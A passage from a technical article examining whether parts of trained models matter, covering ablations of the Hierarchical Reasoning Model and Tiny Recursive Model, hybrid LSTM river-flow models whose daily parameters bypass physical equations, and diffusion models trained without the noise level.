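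On these tasks, the outer loop matters more for training than for running the finished model. A model trained with up to 16 loops kept most of its advantage when it ran only one, and further loops added less. The normalization gains described earlier also help mainly through training.

The last row concerns the training data, which normally combines 400 training tasks, 160 tasks from a related benchmark and the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, whose test answers stay hidden. Dropping the first two groups lowered the score by 10 points, so about three quarters of the original score came from training on the evaluation tasks' own examples. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly stores a separate solution for each task in its weights. In this experiment, though, training on one evaluation task could still improve results on another. ARC Prize guesses that training on each task alone would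 give about 21%, the score of an earlier method that works this way, but didn't test this.

### Why a replaceable part can have sensitive settings

Two of these findings seem to conflict. Changing the number of H or L steps makes HRM worse, which suggests that the hierarchy matters, but replacing the whole hierarchy makes it only slightly worse.

The earlier product a · b · x shows how both can be true. Suppose the correct output is 6x, and training has found a = 2 and b = 3. With b fixed, changing a to 1 gives 3x and changing it to 3 gives 9x, so accuracy is best at a = 2. A network that computes c · x with c = 6 is just as accurate and has no a. The sweep finds which value of a works best with the existing b, while the replacement tests whether a network needs two factors.

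ARC Prize doesn't say whether it retrained HRM for each number of steps. Either way, two and two had an advantage because the parameters, or at least the training settings, already suited it. The sweep also compares HRMs only with one another, so it doesn't show how well a network without the hierarchy would do.

The best number of steps also depends on the task. Jolicoeur-Martineau varied the steps on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. Accuracy was 46.4% with one L step and one cycle, and 55.0% with the standard two of each. All five larger settings scored higher, from 57.5% to 62.3%. So the standard setting is a good choice for ARC-AGI, where Wang and colleagues also saw little benefit from extra computation, but not for Sudoku.

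### The hierarchy also used more computation

ARC Prize matched the transformer and HRM in parameters but not in computation. HRM runs a four-layer module six times per segment, which amounts to 24 layers. If the transformer had eight layers, like the one in Wang and colleagues' comparison, HRM used about three times as much computation.

The extra computation per segment favours HRM, so this confound strengthens the finding that the hierarchy is replaceable. However, HRM's remaining advantage could come from either the hierarchy or the extra computation. Computation alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because the two models performed equally at one outer loop, where HRM also did more computation per segment.

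Some single-level models match HRM on Sudoku with less computation. Ge and colleagues removed the H module, gave the L module eight layers, and ran it once per segment. This model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer that updates a single state 16 times. It solved slightly more puzzles than the published HRM, while a transformer that made only one pass did far worse.

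An HRM with one L step and one cycle runs eight layers per segment, as many as Ge and colleagues' flat model. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiment, reducing HRM to this configuration lowered its score by almost nine points, whereas the flat model scored no lower than the full HRM. The comparison is rough because these are separate studies and neither reports how much scores vary between seeds. But it suggests that HRM needs its extra steps partly because of how it divides the work.

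### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the outer loop and the two states but updates both states with a single network, which has two layers instead of four. It sends the gradient back through a whole cycle instead of the last two steps. Each segment has three cycles, with six updates of z_L for each update of z_H. TRM also averages the weights over training and simplifies the halting signal. The Sudoku version replaces attention with a fixed-size layer that mixes the cells.

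With 7 million parameters or fewer, TRM beat HRM on all four benchmarks: 87.4% against 55.0% on Sudoku, 85.3% against 74.5% on mazes, 44.6% against 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% against 5.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won the first paper award in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It includes ablations on Sudoku, most of which restore one feature of HRM at a time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
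| HRM's halting signal | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights | 79.9% |
| Four layers, with half as many fast steps | 79.5% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| Attention | 74.7% |
| HRM's step counts | 73.7% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortened gradient | 56.5% |
| Original HRM | 55.0% |

The shortened gradient has by far the largest effect. Wang and colleagues justify it with a theorem about networks that have reached a fixed point, where the state no longer changes. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM uses this gradient after only four module runs, when the states are probably still changing. On this benchmark, the shortened gradient seems to have hurt HRM's performance more than the hierarchy could have helped it.

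Seven rows of the table restore a feature of HRM, and their losses total 79 points, but the gap between TRM and HRM is only 32. Restoring the shortened gradient alone accounts for almost all of that gap. The table therefore shows each feature's effect in TRM, which may be very different from its effect in HRM. For example, merging the two networks gained five points in TRM but might gain nothing in a model that still has the shortened gradient.

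A second state does seem useful in TRM, which scored 15.5 points lower with only one. This is consistent with flat models matching HRM, because even the one-state TRM scored 17 points higher than HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the two states without a hierarchy, describing z_H as the current draft of the answer and z_L as working memory. On this account, a network with only one state has to store both in the same place.

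Whether a part can be replaced depends on the task, as with the LSTM's peepholes. Attention lowered accuracy on Sudoku, but the version without it solved none of the mazes.

### What the two states do in a finished HRM

Rodrigues and Kang intervened on the published HRM after training and found that it uses its hierarchy. Setting z_H to zero in every segment lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 points, and doing the same to z_L had a similar effect. Some of this drop may be spoofing, since zeroing z_H in only the last segment caused a larger drop of 26.0 points.

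Freezing a state is a milder intervention, because the network keeps a value it produced. Freezing z_H early on lowered the score by 9.1 points, but freezing z_L made almost no difference. When Rodrigues and Kang copied z_H from one Sudoku into another, the output shifted towards the first puzzle. These results fit Jolicoeur-Martineau's description of z_H as a draft answer. The architecture also encourages this role, because the output layer uses only z_H and training applies a loss to the output after every segment.

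The roles of z_L and z_H were different in mazes. Copying z_L from another maze ruined 43% to 56% of the valid paths from the fifth segment onwards, but copying z_H had little effect until the end. The developing path therefore seems to be mainly in z_L, although the model still needs z_H to produce the final answer.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained simple classifiers on the states. These predicted whether a Sudoku cell broke the row rule with 88.3% accuracy from z_H and 88.2% from z_L. Removing the directions the classifiers used did no more harm than removing random ones. So both states contain information about the rules, but these results show no sign of a split between planning and detail.

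The trained model therefore uses its two-level design, though another design could probably replace it. It may use the levels for something other than their intended purpose, because on Sudoku the state meant to hold an abstract plan holds a draft answer, and the roles of the levels change with the task. The tests don't rule out that the H module also does some planning.

### Reasoning or guessing

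Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM's answer changes from segment to segment, without separating the two modules. They report three findings:

1. HRM can fail on a Sudoku with only one empty cell.
2. The answer doesn't improve evenly, but suddenly becomes correct at one critical step.
3. The network has several fixed points, so it can settle in more than one place.

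They attribute the first finding to a violation of the fixed-point assumption. If a correct answer isn't a fixed point, later segments can change it. HRM's training may contribute, because during training the halting signal usually stops work on a Sudoku after fewer than two segments, while evaluation runs 16. The model would then have had little training in keeping a finished answer unchanged. Ge and colleagues found that more segments still help on average.

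The sudden jumps are compatible with the gradual improvement over 16 steps in Rodrigues and Kang's plots, because those plots are averages over many puzzles. If ten puzzles each jump from wrong to right at a different step, the average rises by 10 points at each of those steps.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to guess until it happens to reach a good fixed point. They propose improving it with more and better guesses, using more varied training data, altered copies of the input and several versions of the model. Their findings are evidence against the view that HRM plans steadily towards a solution. But "guessing" is a loose term, and a search that tries possibilities and then suddenly succeeds could look much the same from outside. Wang and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate Sudoku answers resembled such a search.

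### Removing the puzzle identifier

ARC Prize called the puzzle identifier key to HRM and asked how much it affects performance. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a published TRM, which handles ARC-AGI tasks the same way. The test kept the grids and weights and replaced only the identifier. Accuracy on the 400 public evaluation tasks was 40% with the correct identifiers and zero with a blank identifier or random ones.

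This result was predictable from the design. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the identifier is the only link between a task's examples and its test input. Without it, even a perfect solver could not know which rule to apply to the test grid. The result should therefore carry over to HRM on ARC-AGI, but not to Sudoku, where every puzzle has the same rules.

Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesize that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored program for the task. An accuracy of zero shows only that the network needs the identifier, but the recoloured copies could be used to test the hypothesis. If they are right, giving the network a task's original grid with the identifier of a copy that swaps red and blue should make it apply the rule with those two colours swapped.

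They also found that repeated updates add little here. TRM's accuracy was 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.50% after four. ARC Prize had found much the same for HRM's outer loop.

HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had compared identifiers with example pairs as network input in earlier versions. They said example pairs worked well on larger datasets of a similar kind, but they chose identifiers because these did significantly better on ARC-AGI, which has few examples. They added that switching would be a complex engineering problem. ARC Prize didn't repeat the comparison, and it reports no response from the developers to its finding about the transformer.

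## River-flow models that combine physical equations with a neural network

HRM's designers named one of its modules for planning, but the module's equations didn't require it to plan. Some hydrologists go further by combining a neural network with equations for stored water, hoping the equations will keep their physical meaning after training. Tests on British rivers suggest that they often don't, because the network can undo an equation by changing that equation's parameters every day.

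### A catchment as a bucket

A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. The simplest physical model treats it as a bucket holding an amount of water S, in millimetres spread over the whole area:

dS/dt = P − E − Q,  Q = S/k.

P is rain and snow, E is evaporation (including water that plants give off) and Q is the flow in the river. In the first equation, water is conserved. In the second, the bucket releases a fraction 1/k of its contents each day. If the bucket holds 100 mm and k is 20 days, the flow is 5 mm per day. If 10 mm of rain also falls and 2 mm evaporates, the bucket ends the day with 103 mm.

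Hydrologists usually connect several buckets, such as one each for snow, soil water and groundwater. They fit parameters such as k to past records and then keep them fixed. An LSTM can instead learn to predict the flow directly from the weather. It is usually more accurate on large collections of catchments, but its internal numbers have no units or physical names.

In one popular kind of hybrid, an LSTM takes the weather and the catchment's characteristics as input and outputs new bucket parameters for each day. The bucket equations then compute the flow, and training adjusts the LSTM by backpropagating the gradient through these equations. The design is meant to achieve the accuracy of deep learning with parameters and stores that have a physical meaning. Such a model could also estimate quantities it was not trained on, such as the amount of water in the soil.

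### How daily parameters can undo an equation

Suppose the flow from a catchment really follows Q = S^1.2/24, but the hybrid contains Q = S/k. With 100 mm of water stored, the true flow is 10.5 mm per day, and with 10 mm it is 0.66 mm per day. No fixed k gives both flows. But if the LSTM outputs k = 9.55 in the first case and k = 15.1 in the second, the hybrid gets both right.

This works for any other flow law too, because setting k to S/Q gives whatever flow Q is needed. If S is 100 mm and k can be anything from 1 to 500 days, the equation can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 mm on that day. k should describe how quickly the land drains, but here it corrects a mistake in the equation, even though each value still looks like a reasonable drainage time.

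Conservation of water is harder to get around. Changing k can release water earlier or later, but it can't create any.

A parameter that varies may be describing a real process rather than correcting a mistake. For example, dry soil conducts water less easily than wet soil, so a drainage time that rises every summer could be realistic.

### Accurate predictions from implausible physics

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, tested whether the physical part of a hybrid restricts the LSTM at all. They used CAMELS-GB, a public dataset of daily weather and river flow for 671 catchments in Great Britain. They trained on records from 1980 to 1997 and tested on 1998 to 2008, and they combined the LSTM with three physical structures:

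- *SHM*, the Simple Hydrological Model, is a conventional model with eight parameters. It has stores for snow, soil water, fast flow, interflow (water that moves sideways through the soil) and baseflow (slow seepage from groundwater).
- *Bucket* is the single store described above, with k and a factor that scales evaporation.
- *Nonsense* is deliberately implausible. Water enters the baseflow store first, moves to the interflow store, and only then reaches the soil, which releases it into the river.

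The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)².

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average flow scores 0. These are the median scores over 669 catchments:

| Physical structure | Fixed parameters | Daily parameters from an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
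| None (pure LSTM) | – | 0.87 |

The Bucket hybrid leaves out most of what hydrologists know about catchments, but it did slightly better than the SHM hybrid. The Nonsense hybrid beat the conventional SHM in 60% of the catchments. The pattern also held in 60 catchments with little human influence, so reservoirs and water extraction don't explain it. In those catchments, the pure LSTM and the Bucket hybrid both scored 0.88, the SHM hybrid 0.87, the Nonsense hybrid 0.82 and the conventional SHM 0.76.

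A new hybrid with one bucket performs about as well as the SHM hybrid, so SHM's structure is replaceable in this kind of model. This doesn't show how a trained SHM hybrid uses its stores, just as ARC Prize's replacement of HRM's two modules didn't show how a trained HRM uses those modules.

The physical part did have some effect. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had limited each parameter to a preset range, because training didn't produce a working model otherwise. In the Nonsense hybrid, the drainage times of the first two stores fell to their lower limits, which may have lowered its score. Conservation of water also mattered. The SHM hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the pure LSTM, and 37 of the 44 were also the worst catchments for the conventional SHM. This suggests errors in the weather data. If rainfall records are too low, an LSTM can learn to predict more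 flow than the recorded rain could supply, but a model that conserves water can't.

### Soil moisture as evidence

If a hybrid correctly predicts something that was absent from its training data, that seems to be good evidence that its physics is right. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in each model's soil store with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions made by a computer model rather than measured directly. The median correlation was 0.86 for the SHM hybrid, which was trained only on river flow.

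The other structures scored almost as high, with 0.85 for the Nonsense hybrid and 0.82 for the Bucket hybrid. The conventional SHM also scored 0.86, so letting the LSTM set the parameters did not improve the score. The test is easy because rain fills any store and dry weather empties it, so a model with the wrong structure can still get the timing right.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the amounts are right. If every value in a store were made five times smaller, its correlation with the true values would not change. This matters because the LSTM can change a store's size considerably. In one catchment, the capacity of the Nonsense model's soil store was 399 mm with fixed parameters but averaged 84 mm in the hybrid.

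Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also found a median correlation of 0.96 between the soil stores of the SHM hybrid and the conventional SHM. This is some evidence that the store kept its role, but it would be stronger if we knew the same correlation for the Nonsense hybrid's soil store.

A pure LSTM can supply soil moisture too. Lees and colleagues (2022) trained a simple readout, called a probe, to predict soil moisture from an LSTM's internal memory, and its predictions had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land. But the probe needs soil-moisture data for training, whereas the hybrid doesn't. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues consider the hybrid's one remaining advantage to be that it gives access to variables it wasn't trained to predict.

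Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also looked at how the parameters changed over time. In one catchment, two parameters of the soil store rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, which makes physical sense. In another, most of the parameters rose and fell quickly. The daily parameters had raised the NSE there from 0.73 to 0.90, an improvement four times as large as in the first catchment. They attribute the fast changes to the LSTM compensating for errors in SHM's structure.

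### Entropy as a measure of compensation

In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this compensation. If the physical equations are right, the best parameters should be constant and the LSTM should have little to adjust, but if the equations are wrong, it has to keep changing the parameters.

Their measure is differential entropy, which describes how widely a set of values is spread:

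H(X) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

where p is the probability density of the values. Suppose we rescale a parameter so that its allowed range runs from 0 to 1. If its daily values are spread evenly over the whole range, the entropy is ln 1 = 0. If they are spread evenly over a tenth of it, the entropy is ln 0.1 = −2.3, and for a constant parameter it is minus infinity. The unit is the nat.

With several parameters, each day is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues estimated the entropy from the distances between these points:

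H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(m) + ln c + (d/N) Σ ln ρᵢ.

Here N is the number of points, d is the number of dimensions, and ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its m-th nearest neighbour. The constant c is the volume of the d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If the points are close together, the distances are small and the entropy is low.

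Total entropy isn't a fair way to compare models with different numbers of parameters. Suppose three independent parameters are each spread evenly over a tenth of their range, which gives a total entropy of −6.9. Adding a fourth that stays within a hundredth of its range lowers the total to −11.5. The fourth parameter hardly varies, but adding it makes the LSTM look less active.

They therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes the parameters. All the models in a comparison have the same number of hidden states, each between −1 and 1, and a pure LSTM serves as the baseline. They say the physics made the prediction task easier if a hybrid's entropy is below the baseline, and harder if it is above.

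The measure ignores the order of the days. A parameter that rises and falls once a year has the same entropy as one that takes the same values in random order, although the first could follow the seasons and the second would be hard to explain physically.

### Controlled examples

To test the measure, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues created artificial river flow from an equation they knew. They used real weather from five British catchments and a single store with Q = S^β/k, where β = 1.2 and k = 24, and scaled evaporation by α = 0.8. They then trained a pure LSTM and several hybrids on the artificial flow, each with ten hidden states and five different seeds. All of them fitted it almost perfectly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them, but their parameters and entropies differed:

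| Physical part of the hybrid | Behaviour of its parameters | Hidden-state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The true equation | Almost constant, at the true values | Lowest |
| The true equation plus an unneeded threshold | Almost constant, with the threshold at 0 | Below the pure LSTM |
| One store with Q = S/k and an overflow | k rises at low flow and falls at high flow | Above the pure LSTM |
| Two such stores in a row, without the overflow | Both drainage times vary in the same way | Highest |

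Four more hybrids fitted the pattern. The three with more parts than the true model were below the pure LSTM, and the one without the exponent β was above it.

In the second row, training set the threshold to zero. The threshold is the minimum storage at which the river starts to flow, so a value of zero removes it from the equation. The model didn't need the threshold, but raising it in the trained model would still change the flow.

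These examples favour the measure because the data contained no errors and the true equation was among the candidates, neither of which is true of real catchments.

### Real catchments

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues then trained a pure LSTM and the SHM, Bucket and Nonsense hybrids, each with 64 hidden states, on all 671 British catchments. The pure LSTM was again the most accurate, followed closely by the Bucket hybrid. The median entropies were −151.2 nats for the pure LSTM, −128.2 for the Nonsense hybrid, −113.1 for the SHM hybrid and −111.0 for the Bucket hybrid.

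The pure LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, so by this measure at least one of the three structures helped in only 9%. All three helped in 11 catchments. SHM, which hydrologists would consider the most realistic, had the lowest entropy in only 8 catchments.

The comparison with the pure LSTM depends on the scale of the hidden states. If all 64 varied over ranges half as wide, the entropy would fall by 64 × ln 2, or about 44 nats, which is more than any difference between the medians above. Training could produce narrower or wider ranges for reasons unrelated to the physics. For example, the pure LSTM converts its hidden states directly into a flow, while the hybrids pass theirs through a function that keeps each parameter within its limits, and reaching those limits might require larger internal values. The controlled examples suggest that the measure can still work, but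 they involved only ten hidden states and a much simpler task.

Unlike in the controlled examples, the hybrids also differed in accuracy. The Nonsense hybrid had the lowest median score in the 2024 study, and here it had the lowest entropy of the three. Its LSTM may have been less active partly because it compensated less successfully. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge the difference in accuracy, and they looked more closely at five catchments where all the hybrids were similarly accurate.

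The results in these five catchments were mixed. In catchment 5003, all three structures lowered the entropy, SHM the most. In three others, the pure LSTM had by far the lowest entropy. In catchment 73014, the Nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy, while the SHM hybrid had a higher entropy than the pure LSTM.

### How the Nonsense hybrid skipped its stores

In the plots for catchment 73014, the three stores of the implausible structure delayed and smoothed the rainfall too much when their parameters were fixed. In the hybrid, the LSTM adjusted the baseflow store's drainage time, k, to let water pass straight through, so the amount of water in the store was almost constant. For example, if a store holds 50 mm and receives 10 mm, setting k to 5 days releases 10 mm. If it receives only 2 mm the next day, setting k to 25 days releases 2 mm. The store has no effect on the flow because its outflow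 always equals its inflow.

The LSTM bypassed the soil store in another way. This store has a maximum capacity, and any water beyond that flows out immediately. The LSTM kept the capacity close to the current contents, so the store was always nearly full. If a store holds 80 mm and its capacity is also 80 mm, another 5 mm of rain becomes 5 mm of flow. What remained of the three stores behaved like one store with a short delay.

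The SHM hybrid also departed from its original structure in this catchment. It barely used its baseflow store and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. This improved accuracy only slightly, because SHM was already accurate with fixed parameters. The predicted flows of the two versions looked so similar that comparing them wouldn't have revealed the change in structure.

These parameters still matter, because the bypass depends on their daily values. A drainage time or soil capacity should describe the land, but here the LSTM used them to control the flow. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues inferred this from plots of the stores and parameters. An ablation would test it directly, for example by removing the baseflow store from the trained hybrid and sending its inflow straight to the next store. If the bypass is complete, the predicted flow should hardly change.

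### Objections to the entropy measure

Journal referees Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang asked whether the results depend on the size of the LSTM. Álvarez Chaves (2025), in *Reply to RC1*, answered that size affects the absolute entropies but not the ranking. An earlier analysis of four models with five hidden states had given the same ranking as the later one with ten. Both analyses used the controlled examples, so they don't show that the ranking in real catchments is equally stable.

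Blougouras and Jiang also suggested that low entropy might only mean that the LSTM had learned a convenient way to predict the flow correctly. In catchment 73014, for example, the Nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy but bypassed two stores. The published paper accepts that low entropy doesn't show that a model uses its equations as intended, and recommends inspecting the parameters and stores as well.

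An anonymous referee objected that entropy measures variability rather than correctness, and that noisy data could also make the parameters vary. Alvarez Chaves (2025), in *Reply to RC2*, answered that the pure LSTM provides a reference for each catchment. This comparison accounts for noise that makes prediction equally hard for both models, but not for rainfall records that are consistently too low, because the hybrid has to conserve water and the pure LSTM doesn't. High entropy in the hybrid could then reflect bad data rather than a wrong equation for the flow.

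The same referee argued that letting every parameter change daily gives the LSTM too much freedom, and proposed varying only β, which controls how the soil releases water. Álvarez Chaves at first left this test for future work, but the published paper includes it. With the other seven parameters fixed, the model was only slightly more accurate than the conventional SHM and much less accurate than the full hybrid. It also had higher entropy than the full hybrid.

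Fixing seven parameters left the LSTM fewer ways to bypass the equations, but the entropy went up. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues explain that the LSTM had to correct the whole model through one parameter, which took more activity. This is plausible, but it means that entropy doesn't measure how much of the physics the LSTM has bypassed.

They also ran each physical model with fixed parameters and gave its results to an LSTM as extra inputs. None of these LSTMs was more accurate than one without the extra inputs. Only the Nonsense model's results clearly lowered the entropy, which they did in close to 80% of the catchments. A physical model can therefore make an LSTM's task easier by this measure without being realistic. The Nonsense model may simply provide a usefully delayed version of the rainfall.

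### A module that never switches on

Physical equations can also lose a parameter without a neural network. Janssen and Yang (2026), in *Beware of Complexity Bias*, studied a version of HBV, a widely used Swedish model on which SHM is based. It has 15 parameters, which stay fixed over time. When the water S in its upper store exceeds a threshold UZL, the model adds a fast surface flow of

k₀ · (S − UZL).

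If UZL is higher than S ever gets, this module never switches on and k₀ has no effect, as in the earlier threshold example. Janssen and Yang therefore say that the number of effective parameters depends on the parameter values, and is 14 rather than 15 when the module is off.

They suspected that fitting a model to data tends to switch such modules on, because an extra active parameter can fit some of the noise. To test this, they generated flows with HBV from known parameters and real weather in 401 US catchments, added noise, and fitted the model again. The fitted threshold was usually too low, except in the wet Pacific Northwest, where the module is often active anyway. In about 90% of the simulations, the fitted parameters performed better than the true ones on the data used for fitting but worse on new data.

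In the controlled examples above, training turned off a threshold that the model didn't need, but those data contained no noise. Janssen and Yang's results suggest that with noisy records, fitting could instead turn on a part of the model that corresponds to nothing in the real system. They didn't test hybrid models but expect them to have the same problem.

The effect on accuracy in real rivers seems to be smaller. Penalizing the use of optional modules raised the median NSE on new data by less than 0.01. Choosing the penalties using the test data brought a larger improvement, but that figure is only an upper bound. Janssen and Yang conclude that the bias makes the parameters harder to interpret but isn't the main reason HBV does worse on new data.

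### Physical models that come close to LSTMs

All the British hybrids were trained on long records from hundreds of catchments, which favours a pure LSTM. Physical equations should help more when data are scarce. The anonymous referee suggested testing the models in catchments whose flow records were not used in training. Alvarez Chaves replied that the LSTM overrides the physics during training, so the training catchments are the natural place to look for this effect. That is reasonable for studying the override, but it doesn't show whether the physics would improve predictions in other catchments.

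A hybrid can also be accurate without relying much on daily parameters. Feng and colleagues (2022) combined HBV with an LSTM and came within 0.02 of a pure LSTM's median NSE on US catchments. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) attributes only 0.018 of the score to daily parameters and most of the improvement to running 16 copies of HBV in parallel and averaging them. In a later study that Xia cites, 16 copies with fixed parameters scored 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a single copy.

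Feng and colleagues' model also estimated evaporation and groundwater's share of the flow, and both estimates agreed well with independent data products. The groundwater share is probably a harder test than soil moisture, because it depends on how the model divides water between its stores. But hydrologists usually estimate this share from the river's flow record, and the model had trained on river flow.

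Xia objects that a mixture of 16 models is no longer a simple physical structure, and asks whether one model with fixed parameters could match an LSTM. His model, CaRT⁺, has 14 internal states and 35 parameters per catchment, and no neural network changes the parameters from day to day. He started from a model with 11 parameters and improved it step by step with help from AI agents. Each change had to follow from a physical hypothesis and obey rules such as conservation of water.

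In 602 British catchments, CaRT⁺ had a median NSE of 0.863, compared with 0.869 and 0.862 for two kinds of LSTM. In 593 US catchments it scored 0.765, compared with 0.751 and 0.754. In 505 Australian catchments that Xia hadn't used to develop it, it scored 0.778, compared with 0.762 and 0.753. When three training runs of each model were averaged, the LSTM ensembles scored 0.003 to 0.012 higher than the CaRT⁺ ensemble.

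These results come from a single preprint, but they suggest that a model can approach LSTM accuracy without changing its parameters every day. The kind of bypass that the Nonsense hybrid used is impossible in CaRT⁺. Its parts could still compensate for one another's errors, because Xia chose which changes to keep by how well the model predicted river flow. He also removed groups of changes and retrained the model, which shows how much each group contributes to accuracy. Checking whether a store holds the amount of water its name implies would require measurements of soil water, snow or groundwater.

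## The noise level in diffusion models and the step size in neural ODEs

The hybrid river models could bypass an equation because the LSTM's daily parameters made up for it. A network can also do without an input if it can work out the same information from another input. This seems to happen in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Their formula includes the noise level of each image as an input to the network, but many of them work nearly as well without it. Conversely, a trained neural ODE may depend on the step size of its numerical solver, which doesn't appear in the differential equation that defines the network.

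### Why a diffusion model takes the noise level as an input

To train a denoising diffusion model, the software takes an image x and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = a(t)x + b(t)ε.

Here t is the noise level, which the software draws at random for each example, and a and b are fixed functions. In flow matching, a closely related method, z = (1 − t)x + tε, so t = 0 gives the clean image and t = 1 gives pure noise. The network receives z and t and learns to predict a target made from x and ε. Some models predict the noise ε, others the clean image x, and flow matching models predict the velocity, ε − x. To generate a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, lowering the noise level a little each time.

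A single network handles all noise levels, and the right output depends on the level. For example, a faint speckle might be noise in one image and fur in another. Designers therefore pass t to the network as an extra input, a practice called noise conditioning.

### Training without the noise level

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, trained a range of models with and without this input. They scored the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images by the statistics of features from an image-recognition network. Lower is better. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs:

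| Model | Sampler | Network evaluations | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDDPM | Random | 500 | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| ADM | Random | 250 | 2.70 | 5.27 |
| DDIM | Random | 1,000 | 3.18 | 5.41 |
| DDIM | Deterministic | 100 | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| EDM | Deterministic (Heun) | 35 | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| uEDM | Deterministic (Heun) | 35 | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| Flow matching | Deterministic (Euler) | 100 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
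| Flow matching | Deterministic (Heun) | 99 | 2.87 | 2.63 |
| Flow matching | Deterministic (RK45) | about 127 | 2.53 | 2.63 |

Unlike a deterministic sampler, a random sampler adds fresh noise at each step. Euler, Heun and RK45 are methods for solving differential equations, and Euler is the least accurate of the three.

Most of the diffusion models got somewhat worse without the noise level. Only DDIM with the deterministic sampler failed, and its images still had recognizable shapes, though they were noisy or oversaturated. Flow matching improved with two of its three solvers, but its best score, 2.53, came from a model that received the noise level. The pattern was similar on other data. Flow matching improved from 5.15 to 4.85 on small ImageNet pictures, and EDM worsened from 2.64 to 3.59 on faces.

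Sun and colleagues designed uEDM to work without the noise level t. EDM multiplies the network's output by a factor that depends on t, so the output has to compensate for that factor. In uEDM the factor is always 1.

The noise level is nearly replaceable in flow matching and uEDM. In EDM, it is replaceable only if a rise in FID from 1.99 to 3.36 is acceptable for the purpose. Testing whether a model trained with the noise level uses it would require giving that model the wrong noise level and checking whether its outputs change. The sampler still uses t to set how far it moves at each step.

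### How an image reveals its own noise level

If an image is flat grey, with every value equal to 0, flow matching's formula gives the noisy version z = tε, whose values have a standard deviation of t. We can therefore estimate t from the spread of values in a single noisy image, with a relative error of about 1/√(2d) for an image with d values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the error is about 1.3%, or about 0.006 when t is 0.5.

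Sun and colleagues derive the same result for a dataset of any single image. Given the noisy image z, the variance of the possible noise levels is about t²/(2d). They also show that a network that isn't given t learns to output the average of the best answers for all the noise levels that could have produced z, weighted by their probability. If only a narrow range of levels is plausible, that average is almost the same as the best answer for the true level. On real images, they found that the error from averaging was about a thousandth of the size of the target.

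Real images vary, so a network can't compare the noisy image with a known original. Helbling, Gutierrez Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *What Time Is It?*, get around this by looking at directions in which clean images hardly differ. Suppose most of the variation between images lies in k of the d possible directions. In each of the remaining d − k directions, the noisy image has a variance of

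t² + (1 − t)²σ²,

where σ² is the small variance of clean images there. If σ² is 0.01 and the measured variance is 0.2525, then t must be 0.5. The estimate is more precise when there are more of these directions, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(d − k).

Their estimator, which uses no neural network, had a mean absolute error of 0.006 on CIFAR-10. On compressed versions of two face datasets, the error was 0.021 for FFHQ and 0.018 for CelebA-HQ.

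Helbling and colleagues also measured how much hiding t increases the error in flow matching. Even a perfect network that knows t can't predict the velocity exactly, because many combinations of an image and noise give the same z. They call the resulting error the coupling variance. In a simplified model of the data, they prove that the extra error from hiding t is of order 1/(d − k) times the coupling variance. In trained networks, hiding t raised the loss by less than 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and accounted for less than 2% of it on the face datasets. Changing how images are paired with noise during training had about 25 times as large an effect on CIFAR-10.

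These percentages may understate the harm from hiding t, because most of the loss is error that no network could remove. Hiding t also changed image quality little, which is better evidence that the harm is small.

This shows that the information is available, but not that trained networks use it. Helbling and colleagues leave open which signals the networks rely on. Sun and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They trained a small separate network to predict t from z and gave the main network this prediction instead of the true value. The results were about the same as when the main network wasn't given a noise level, as we would expect if it was already estimating t about as well as the small one. A more direct test would be to change the amount of noise only in the directions where images hardly vary, and check whether the network responds as if t had changed.

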